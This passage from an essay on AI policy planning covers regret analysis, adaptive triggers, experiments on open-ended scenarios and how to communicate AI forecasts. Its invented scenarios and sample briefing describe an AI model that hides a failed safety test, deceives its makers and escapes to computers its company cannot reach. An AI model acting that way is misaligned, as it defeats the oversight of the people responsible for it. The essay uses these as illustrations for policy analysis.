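A policy's *regret* is its loss minus the smallest loss possible in the same future. For example, halting has a regret of 60 in the middle column because the country gives up medicines and growth it could have had safely.

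Preparing adds 10 to the government's loss in every future. If AI is about to escape control, the inspectors notice in time in three cases out of four, and the resulting halt adds another 20. In the fourth case, the government loses another 100. The expected loss in this scenario is 10 + 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 50.

Preparing has the smallest worst-case regret, although it isn't the best policy in any single future. A minister who picks the best policy for the future her staff predict will therefore never choose it.

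She still needs a rough idea of the odds. If the first two futures are equally likely, preparing has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of losing control is between about 17 and 50 percent. Below that range she should leave companies alone, and above it she should halt training now. So an adviser who puts the chance at 20 percent and one who puts it at 45 percent can support the same policy without agreeing on the odds. Lempert hopes this kind of planning can repair the conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public, and this is one way it could help.

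The next step is to find out why preparing sometimes fails, which in the example is because the inspectors notice too late. Suppose the government also makes companies report large training runs before they begin. This adds 3 to the loss in every future but raises the chance of a timely warning to 90 percent. The total loss in the last future falls to 13 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 41, and the worst regret falls from 30 to 21.

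But comparing policies across many futures doesn't always favour a moderate policy. If losing control counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, even the improved version of preparing has a worst regret of 111, while the worst regret for halting now is still 60.

### Deciding in advance when to change course

*Dynamic adaptive planning* adds rules for changing a policy as events unfold. A government chooses its signposts, sets the level at which each will trigger a change, and decides beforehand what that change will be. For example, it might commit to halting large training runs for 90 days if inspectors find that a model can copy itself to outside computers. An official already convinced that AI is harmless could explain away such a finding, but this is harder if she signed the rule a year earlier.

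CFG defined its nine conditions in measurable terms, so some of them could serve as triggers. Two examples are that anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations, and that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. The condition on misuse is less suitable, because a government that waited for it would be acting after the harm had occurred. CFG counts misuse as large-scale if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3 percent in an election result.

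Triggers also depend on measurements that keep their meaning, but in Kelly's future AI keeps changing what people mean by employment, the economy and even AI. A company might also train its models to stay just below a threshold. A plan therefore needs fixed review dates as well as triggers. If emergency powers expire after a year unless parliament renews them, somebody has to look at the evidence again even if no trigger has been reached.

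RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar national strategy for the United States. It aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to give the country's leaders as many long-term options as possible. It doesn't aim to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down. This could leave leaders with fewer options, because a government that doesn't prepare to slow down may not be able to do so later.

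### Can a story make people comfortable with uncertainty?

The second step of the hypothesis requires a story to change how people feel about not knowing. A small experiment suggested that this is possible. *Opening the Closed Mind* (Djikic, Oatley and Moldoveanu, 2013) compared 100 people who had read either short stories or essays. The story readers reported a lower need for closure.

According to Pacific Standard's *Want to Learn How to Think?*, University of Toronto students each read one of eight stories or one of eight essays, then rated their agreement with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". The effect was stronger among people who read a lot. To explain the effect, the researchers suggested that readers of fiction can think through events without having to reach a decision, and can try out the thinking of people they dislike. They didn't know how long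 the effect would last.

A later experiment did not find the effect. In *Opening the closed mind?*, Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) had 111 students read either two literary stories or two essays, and the groups didn't differ in need for closure, creativity or any other outcome. The two experiments had samples of about the same size, so it would be unwise to rely on either result alone, but together they give little reason to expect that reading a short story will make a minister more patient.

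Carbone, Pitt and colleagues (2026), in *Art opening minds*, suggest that the stories in the failed replication, at about 5,000 words, may have been too short, and they tested films instead. Some students watched *Memento* in its original scrambled order and others watched it in chronological order. In a second experiment, people saw an event in *Jackie Brown* through the eyes of one character or several. The more complex versions didn't make viewers more open-minded. Viewers of either version differed from people who saw no film only in cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. These results give some reason to doubt that presenting several perspectives on AI will, by itself, open a reader's mind.

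Orazi, Lei and Bove, in *The effect of ending disclosure on the persuasiveness of narrative PSAs*, compared the same stories with and without their endings, which none of the studies above did. They used public service announcements about health and road safety. In one experiment, 131 students watched a film from New Zealand in which time stops just before two cars collide, letting the drivers admit their mistakes. The researchers showed the crash to half of the students and cut the last four seconds for the other half.

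The students who didn't see the crash were less persuaded to drive carefully. The same thing happened with a written story about drunk driving and with one about a man who eats too much sugar and goes to the doctor for his test results. In the three experiments, leaving out the ending reduced persuasion by a third to two thirds of a standard deviation. People who knew the ending thought more about what the characters could have done to prevent it. Where the researchers measured fear, it was about the same in both groups, so it didn't cause the difference.

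A fourth experiment, on 165 American drivers who drank alcohol at least weekly, also measured need for closure, the desire for definite answers. Leaving out the ending weakened the message most among people with a high need for closure, but made it more persuasive among the few with a very low need.

People who weren't given an ending felt less pressure to act, which seems to support the hypothesis, but the actions were sensible ones, such as slowing down and not driving drunk. If AI scenarios work the same way, an open ending could make a minister less keen both to ban AI research and to hire inspectors. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because readers of the sugar story could easily work out what happened next. When another group had to guess the diagnosis, 89 percent said diabetes. Readers can't easily work out the ending of a scenario in which AI might bring abundance, catastrophe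 or neither.

### Exercises with policymakers

The most encouraging evidence that open-ended scenarios reduce the pressure for drastic action is still that freight experts moved towards flexible plans after a day with several scenarios. Researchers could run a similar test with scenarios about AI, because several organisations already run exercises for officials.

The most promising source of evidence is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Four to twelve players act as political leaders and heads of technology companies for about four hours, and each round covers two years. The organisers survey players before and after the game, as a test requires, but CSER says the results are still to come. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the impressions of people who ran 43 of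 these games and also leaves the players' evaluations to later work.

Even when the results appear, they will be hard to apply to the hypothesis. The game is partly meant to make radical change from AI, and its risks, feel more plausible. It also puts players in something like a race, so a player who favours drastic action afterwards may be reacting to the race rather than to the uncertainty.

RAND has run more exercises with policymakers. Girven reports 52 two-hour runs of nine AGI crises, which also included researchers and people from industry. The team records players' discussions, decisions and hesitations, but Girven doesn't mention measuring their views before and after. Kestin and Soares did survey their audience's views before and after, but that audience heard a talk that argued for one side.

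A Canadian workshop suggests that an open-ended set of scenarios can lead to drastic proposals. In March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss five futures for 2030, in which AI stalls, becomes powerful but fragile, leads to competition between superintelligent systems, gives one actor overwhelming power, or escapes control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the recommendations included preventing anyone in the world from building AGI or superintelligence until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process.

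That recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake. The ban would end once the risk was tolerable, and it came with milder proposals such as encouraging the use of reliable AI. But it doesn't suggest that open-ended scenarios made participants less inclined towards drastic action. The organisers had chosen the scenarios to highlight neglected dangers, which may have influenced the recommendation more than the lack of a ranking did. There was also no record of what participants would have recommended beforehand, and some may not agree with the final text.

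### Discomfort, vagueness and delay

Kelly writes that people hate uncertainty more than bad news. If so, a minister who reads an open-ended scenario may seize on an answer sooner than one who reads a story with an ending. She might choose the scenario in a set that best fits the latest news, or ask an adviser which one is true. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, found that people with a higher need for closure, or preference for definite answers, were more inclined to choose a fictional story when offered different texts about migration. One possible reason is that most stories reach a conclusion, while open-ended scenarios don't.

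A planner could leave a scenario's ending open but specify the next steps. A minister may not know whether AI progress will level off, but she can know that inspectors report in June, that a certain finding triggers a halt, and that parliament votes again in a year. Knowing this could satisfy much of her wish for an answer. This is only a plausible idea, and it would be worth comparing open-ended scenarios with and without such a plan.

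Critics can also object that nobody can prove an open-ended scenario wrong. Kelly's scenario, in which we still don't know in 2029 whether AGI is possible, is hard to score because some people will say they know. Forecasts about signposts can solve part of this problem. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day event, organised with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, at which professional forecasters and subject experts used both scenarios and forecasts to judge policies. The participants were most optimistic about export controls on AI models and limits on how outside software can use those models, especially to stop AI from improving itself.

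Scoring forecasts of this kind would show whether the forecasters are reliable, but not whether the scenarios covered the right futures. Adding forecasts also makes a set of scenarios less open, because readers can infer from them which scenario the forecasters find most likely. Adding them still seems worthwhile when a government doesn't have enough money to prepare for everything.

The most serious objection is that open-ended scenarios can provide an excuse for delay. A company that opposes regulation can argue that governments should do nothing for now, to keep their options open while the future is uncertain. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from deep uncertainty. It recommends giving regulators the power and resources to act early and expand their response if necessary, and making rules that adapt quickly as conditions change.

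Keeping an option open usually costs money now, as AI Futures Project found when it planned for a pause that nobody could yet verify. Other people can also close options while a government waits. In CFG's hacking story, for example, a company releases a model that nobody can withdraw. When advised to wait, a minister can ask which option the delay preserves and what she must fund this year to keep it.

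### An experiment on officials

Researchers could test this hypothesis directly by randomly assigning officials to read a utopian scenario, a dystopian one, an open-ended one or none. RAND has shown that suitable people will take part in this kind of exercise, since 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts joined ten sessions about an AI-generated virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*).

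The three scenarios should start with the same text, as CFG's paired endings do. For instance, in 2028 a laboratory finishes a model that could run its own research, and the government has to decide what to allow. In the utopian version, the model cures diseases and stays under control. In the dystopian version, it deceives its makers and escapes. The open-ended version stops before anyone knows how the model will behave, then describes what is still uncertain and which events would help settle it. The three scenarios should be equally long and vivid, and the control group should read an unrelated text of the same length.

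Before and after reading, everyone would fill in a questionnaire on need for closure and give probabilities for several outcomes, as well as the chance that a warning would come in time. They would then choose between policies that are equally forceful at first but differ in how easily a government can undo them:

- a 90-day halt to large training runs, or a permanent ban
- one year of money for a national AI project, or a ten-year commitment that is costly to cancel
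- access to a new model for selected users, or its release for anyone to download

The last pair is about permissive policies. If open-ended scenarios make people value their options, fewer participants should choose the download. Participants should also be able to do nothing or take a cheap precaution, such as hiring inspectors, so that researchers can distinguish flexibility from simple delay.

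The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30 percent of those who read the dystopian story choose the permanent ban, compared with 15 percent of those who read the open-ended one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 118 people in each of the four groups, or 472 in all. RAND's 119 participants would be enough for only one group. Researchers could start with just the dystopian and open-ended groups, with 236 people. Participants should answer alone before any discussion, so that one persuasive colleague can't sway the whole room.

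Readers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe would help explain any difference in their choices. If readers of the open-ended scenario choose fewer irreversible policies but also think a catastrophe less likely, the text may simply have reassured them. If their estimates match those of the dystopian group and their need for closure is lower, the hypothesis would have much stronger support. If they also lose interest in hiring inspectors, an open ending has the same drawback for AI as it had for road safety. Researchers should repeat the questions a month or two later, since the effects of the politicians' statements in the survey by Battiston and colleagues had disappeared after about two months.

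## How should forecasts about AI be communicated?

An adviser who gives a minister a scenario also has to tell her how likely it is. The adviser can express this in words or numbers, with one date or a range of dates, and with or without conditions. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but mostly with statements about climate, disease or military operations.

### What readers think "very unlikely" means

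The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means more than 90 percent, "likely" more than 66, "unlikely" less than 33 and "very unlikely" less than 10. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed sentences from a 2007 IPCC report to 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60 percent of them students. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the writers had in mind and gave the lowest and highest values it could have.

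Readers interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC defines them. Among those who saw only the words, 3 percent gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the IPCC's definition. For "very unlikely", about half gave a range entirely above 10 percent. Letting another group open a table of definitions at any time made no difference to that last result. At least one of the "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, which probably added to the confusion. Still, an adviser who tells a board that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely", meaning less than 10 percent, should expect some members to think the chance is about 20 percent.

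Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numbers are printed beside them. In one study, almost 11,000 people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports, and half of them saw wording such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". The journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that adding the numbers raised the share of correct interpretations from 27 to 40 percent. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, adds that it also made interpretations more alike across languages. But most readers still misinterpreted the terms even with the numbers. Budescu suspected that their opinions about the climate had influenced their answers, and opinions about AI could easily have the same effect.

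Organisations also define the same word differently. "Very likely" starts at 90 percent for the IPCC but at 80 percent for the US Director of National Intelligence. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, based their definitions on how people ordinarily use the words, and readers understood these better than the official ones. In Budescu's figures, around 40 percent of readers' answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. Part of that gain arises because the new definitions of the extreme terms cover more of the scale, so answers are more likely to fall within them. It is still sensible to choose definitions that readers would have guessed.

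These were members of the public. One IPCC author told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms, because none had raised a serious objection. That is weak evidence, since people who misread a word usually don't realize they have.

### What officials do with a number

The best evidence on officials comes from *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017). Friedman and colleagues questioned 407 people at two American military colleges, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels, with some civilians from intelligence agencies and the State Department. The officials read about fictional operations, such as a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that the chance was 65 percent. They then rated on seven-point scales how much they supported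 the mission, and how much they supported waiting for more information.

In one college, where 199 officials read only the hostage story, numbers lowered average support for the mission from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. In the other college, 208 officials read about three operations with varying odds, and numbers had almost no effect on average support. But when these officials read the hostage story with the same odds as in the first college, numbers lowered their support by 0.92 points, close to the first college's 0.81. The effect therefore looks real for that story, but it is unclear how many other decisions it applies to. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers lowered support by an average of 0.45 points.

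The experiment found the opposite of what many intelligence professionals had expected. One leading textbook author warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist", which could make leaders too ready to act. One possible explanation for the result is that an official who likes a plan can take "likely" to mean 80 percent, whereas 65 percent plainly leaves a 35 percent chance that the hostages are somewhere else. If so, a minister considering a crash programme might be more careful when her advisers put a number on its chance of success. But numbers could also prompt action, since someone who would have ignored an "unlikely" catastrophe may be alarmed by a 10 percent chance of one.

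When the officials and members of the public estimated probabilities themselves, using percentages made them more overconfident than using words did, especially those who were least accurate. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. Statements these officials considered 90 percent likely to be true were true only 58 percent of the time. They answered a survey quickly, without consulting colleagues or doing research, so a ministry's prepared forecasts may be better. Two minutes of training improved the answers significantly, so an organisation that publishes percentages about AI has little excuse for not training the people who produce them.

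### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Advisers sometimes leave out their doubts because they fear that people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens by giving 1,122 people short texts about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One text put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

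People's average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop for the range could be due to chance. In a second experiment, halving or doubling the range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. Ranges may reduce trust only slightly partly because readers don't notice how wide they are. If a forecast for AGI runs from 2027 to 2060, the adviser should explain what that means, for example that the forecast can't settle whether a law is needed before the next election.

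*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) also tested a projection, which is closer to an AI forecast than a current unemployment figure is. In May 2020, British adults read that about 591 Covid-19 deaths a day were expected in the following week, and some also saw the range, from 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its producers. The vague sentence about uncertainty again lowered trust in the number. In a larger experiment on current hospital figures, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale.

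Not all the evidence agrees. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which giving a range for future Covid-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research on environmental health in which 25 to 49 percent of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20 percent saw them as a sign of dishonesty. A projection for next week is also much easier to believe than one for the next decade. The safest lesson for an adviser on AI is to avoid saying "there is considerable uncertainty" unless a number follows.

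### One date or a spread of dates

Suppose a forecasting team gives these probabilities for the arrival of AGI (the figures are invented):

| Arrival | Probability | Probability by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031–35 | 23% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The *mode*, or most likely single year, is 2027. (The 23 percent for 2031–35 covers five years, so it averages less than 5 percent a year.) The *median*, or the year in which the running total passes 50 percent, is 2030. The forecast has no average date, because "never" can't be averaged with years.

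A headline about this forecast with room for one number could say that AGI has a 57 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. "Experts predict AGI in 2027" would be a natural headline but a badly misleading one, because the team thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will not arrive that year. "AGI not expected until 2030" is also wrong, because it hides a 47 percent chance of an earlier arrival. The dispute over AI 2027's title came largely from readers treating its modal forecast as a median.

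Full probabilities also help because people need different amounts of evidence before they act. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) proves that each farmer does at least as well with well-calibrated probabilities as with a forecast of a single outcome. Similarly, two agencies might each be deciding whether to prepare for AGI by the end of 2028. If preparing costs the first agency a quarter of the loss it would prevent and costs the second half, the first should prepare if the chance is above 25 percent and the second if it is above 50 percent. The table gives 35 percent by that date, so only the first should prepare. If they had heard only "2030", both would probably have waited.

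The usefulness of a detailed forecast depends on its calibration, and nobody can yet know whether forecasts of AGI are calibrated. An overconfident team that publishes a full table of probabilities may do more harm than one that publishes a modest range.

### "If AI advances quickly" and "AI will advance quickly"

A conditional forecast describes what would happen if something else were true. Reporters often drop the condition, which makes the forecast sound like a plain prediction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can get lost. It asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public what they expected overall and what they would expect in a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and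 industrial tasks faster than people.

The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2050 from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Overall | If AI progress is rapid | 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of the American economy | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
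| Labour force participation | 58% | 55% | 45.5% to 61% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. An economist with typical answers would therefore give only about a 7 percent chance (0.14 × 0.5) that AI progress is rapid *and* participation falls below 55 percent. A popular article can report a scenario's probability, as Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* did when it printed the 14 percent along with the scenario and warned readers not to confuse a possibility with something inevitable.

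Comparing scenarios also shows how much of a predicted change is due to AI. Labour force participation was 62.6 percent in 2025. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists forecast a fall to 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow, partly because the population is ageing. Rapid progress lowers the forecast by about four more points, to 55 percent. The economists attributed roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

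Conditional questions can also show what people disagree about. Karger and colleagues found that the experts differed mainly over what very capable AI would do to the economy and less over how fast AI would improve. Two economists who argue about growth in 2050 may agree about the technology and disagree about how quickly firms can use it, but a minister listening to them might assume that one doubts the technology.

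The survey also asked about policies. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected a retraining programme to raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people. This estimate is closer to what a minister needs than a forecast of unemployment, because it compares the outcomes with and without the programme.

A conditional forecast doesn't imply that the condition causes the outcome. Rapid AI progress might accompany high growth partly because rich, stable countries can afford more data centres. So a forecast of 3.5 percent growth if AI advances quickly doesn't mean that subsidising AI would produce 3.5 percent growth. The survey's question about retraining avoids much of this problem because respondents estimate what would change if the government introduced the policy.

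### An average that nobody believes

Suppose five experts put the chance of some AI disaster at 5 percent and five others put it at 75 percent. The average is 40 percent, which none of them believes. The average would be the same if all ten had said 40 percent, but a minister should respond differently to the two cases. When the experts are split, she should find out why they disagree, since one group may know something the other doesn't or be making a mistake.

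An adviser should therefore show how much the experts' answers differ, as well as the average. Each expert's own range doesn't show this disagreement. The 80 percent ranges in the economic survey describe how unsure the economists were about their own forecasts, and ten economists who agreed completely could all give the same wide range.

Telling people that experts disagree may reduce trust more than giving them a range of estimates. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, review experiments in which people read conflicting findings about whether red meat causes cancer, and trusted scientists less afterwards. Gretton and Mastroianni suggest that health officials present a united front when they truly agree. Experts on AI risk don't agree, and a minister will eventually meet one who disagrees with her adviser. It seems better for her to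 hear about the disagreement from her adviser, though nobody has tested this with ministers.

### Dates, changes and scores

Forecasts about AI go out of date quickly. The economic survey closed in February 2026, months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up, so some of the economists might no longer give rapid progress only a 14 percent chance. Anyone who quotes that figure should also give the survey's date.

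A change in a forecast can also reflect less new information than it seems to. If 2027 ends without AGI and the team with the AGI table has learned nothing else, the remaining probabilities have to add up to 100 percent again, so the team divides each of them by 0.8. The chance of arrival in 2028 rises from 15 to about 19 percent, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 57 to about 46 percent, and the median moves to 2031. A newspaper could report that experts had "delayed" AGI, although the team had learned only that it did not arrive in 2027.

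A public log of forecast changes would prevent some of this confusion. Each entry should give the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change, and should distinguish the passing of time from new evidence, a new model or a new definition of AGI. It also helps to survey the same experts each time, because a change in who answers can shift the average. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel follows a group of experts over time for this purpose.

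Stating uncertainty at the start seems to protect trust when a forecast changes later. In an experiment on Covid-19 vaccine announcements, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, had people read either a confident announcement or one that gave a range and explained it. When new evidence showed the vaccine to be less effective than announced, those who had read the range lost less trust in the government's representative. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* found that people also lost less trust in an artificial agent after it made a mistake if its advice had included a measure of uncertainty. Neither experiment involved forecasts that changed several times in two years, as forecasts about AGI have.

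The log also lets anyone score old forecasts, starting with the team's 20 percent at the end of 2027 and its 35 percent a year later. But these scores are closely linked, because if AGI arrives late, all the early figures will look too high. According to the monsoon paper, a single season can't show whether flood forecasts are useful, because the flood either happens or it doesn't, so researchers have to combine many seasons and regions. AGI can arrive only once, so a team also needs to be scored on many smaller questions, such as test results, company revenue or the passage of a law. A good record on those would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the team estimates the risk of extinction well.

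### Can anyone put a number on catastrophe?

Some critics conclude that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are too weakly grounded to guide policy. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk, and forecasters can't build a track record on events that have never happened. On this view, "10 percent" is somebody's hunch, but in a briefing it looks as reliable as a flood risk based on a century of measurements.

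The usual reply is that decisions still rely on a hunch about probability when nobody states a number. A government that won't spend 20 units to prevent a loss of 100 is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 20 percent. Friedman and colleagues add that a stated number, even if wrong, is clear enough for other people to challenge.

The critics are right that the figures are weak, but this matters more for some decisions than others. Experts who put the chance of that loss anywhere from 2 to 30 percent can all support paying 1 unit to prevent it, but their estimates are too far apart to show whether paying 20 is worthwhile. The adviser should tell the decision-maker this and look for a cheaper precaution or better evidence, instead of reporting an average of 16 percent.

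*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that, as in insurance, one group should write detailed stories of disasters and a separate group of underwriters should estimate how often such events would occur. This should stop writers from judging the likelihood of their own stories, and research on vivid detail gives good reason to prevent that. The paper argues that the separation can calm exaggerated fears of enormous disasters, but part of its mathematics assumes that the underwriters' errors get smaller as disasters get bigger. For AI the opposite seems more likely, because there is no data on the largest disasters. Dividing the work this way is still a good idea without that assumption.

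In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar would limit stories about AI to a "technological horizon", the set of possible futures that we can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. Within that horizon, Lazar recommends asking what dangers and opportunities a plausible new ability would create, without predicting how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that act for their users will enter an economy dominated by a few large platforms, so they will tend to concentrate power further. That tendency is a reason to design agents differently now, but it doesn't mean that the platforms are certain to win.

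The rule still allows speculation about superhuman AI, because Lazar thinks transformative AI probably lies within the horizon. It could arrive within a decade, from today's companies, with a design similar to current systems and in a world much like ours. Readers who doubt any of these claims should place it outside the horizon. The argument is stronger for an arrival in 2028 than for one in 2045, when the technology and institutions may have changed beyond recognition. Scenarios should therefore become less detailed as they move further from the present.

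Lazar also claims that conditional statements can't plausibly add to hype. That is true of the statements as written, but they can add to hype when a headline drops the condition. For example, "If agents become reliable, they could replace most office work" can become "Agents could replace most office work."

### Rewriting an alarming prediction

Suppose a minister's adviser reads this in a newspaper: "AI will take over its own development in 2027, and humans will lose control." The sentence presents the most likely year as if it were certain and treats the loss of control as a consequence of the first event. The adviser could replace it with a short briefing like this one, which applies the percentages from the AGI table to a different event. All its figures and events are invented.

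> **Automated AI research: briefing of 7 December 2026**
>
> It is more likely than not (57 percent) that by the end of 2030 AI systems will do all the research at a leading AI company without human help. The most likely single year is 2027, at 20 percent. The chance rises to 80 percent by the end of 2035, which leaves a 20 percent chance that it happens later or never. If it happens by the end of 2030, the chance that people lose control of such a system within two years is about 10 percent, though the eight forecasters' answers ranged from 1 to 30 percent. The chance of both events is therefore about 6 percent. These figures are judgements, as there are no past cases to count. Two stories illustrate what could happen, but neither is a forecast. In both, a company lets its models choose their own experiments in 2028, and one model hides a failed safety test. In the first, staff have stopped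 reading most of the results, and by the time they notice, copies are running on computers that the company can't reach. In the second, an inspector spots the gap the next morning, and the company shuts the model down and goes back to approving each experiment. The forecasters will move their dates earlier if an outside evaluator confirms that AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and later if two new flagship models in a row bring no improvement on long projects. They will review the forecast on 1 June 2027, or within a week of either event.

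Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink any scenario in which AGI arrives late, and bring its dates forward, once AI can finish such projects or does more than half of AI research.

The evidence for the parts of the briefing varies a great deal:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A number beside each probability word | Experiments on the public in 24 countries, about the climate |
| Exact percentages for officials | Experiments at two American military colleges, with a clear effect on one story |
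| Numbers instead of "some uncertainty" | Experiments on the public in several countries, about statistics and Covid-19 |
| A spread of dates | A proof that assumes calibrated forecasts |
| Admitting doubt before a revision | A vaccine trial and an experiment with an artificial agent |
| Separate conditions and the range of expert answers | Reasonable, but untested in a briefing on AI |
| Two stories of similar length | Reasonable in theory, but pairs of stories have made some forecasts worse |
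| Signposts and a review date | Reasonable, but untested in a briefing on AI |

The two stories are the part of the briefing most likely to backfire, as pairs of stories did for the students who forecast phone sales, so the briefing puts the probabilities first. An adviser who is short of space should cut both stories rather than just one.

Nobody has tested the briefing as a whole, and it may be about ten times as long as a minister has time to read. Her adviser should assume that she will read the first sentence and repeat it from memory in a meeting. She would be able to repeat "more likely than not by the end of 2030" fairly accurately.
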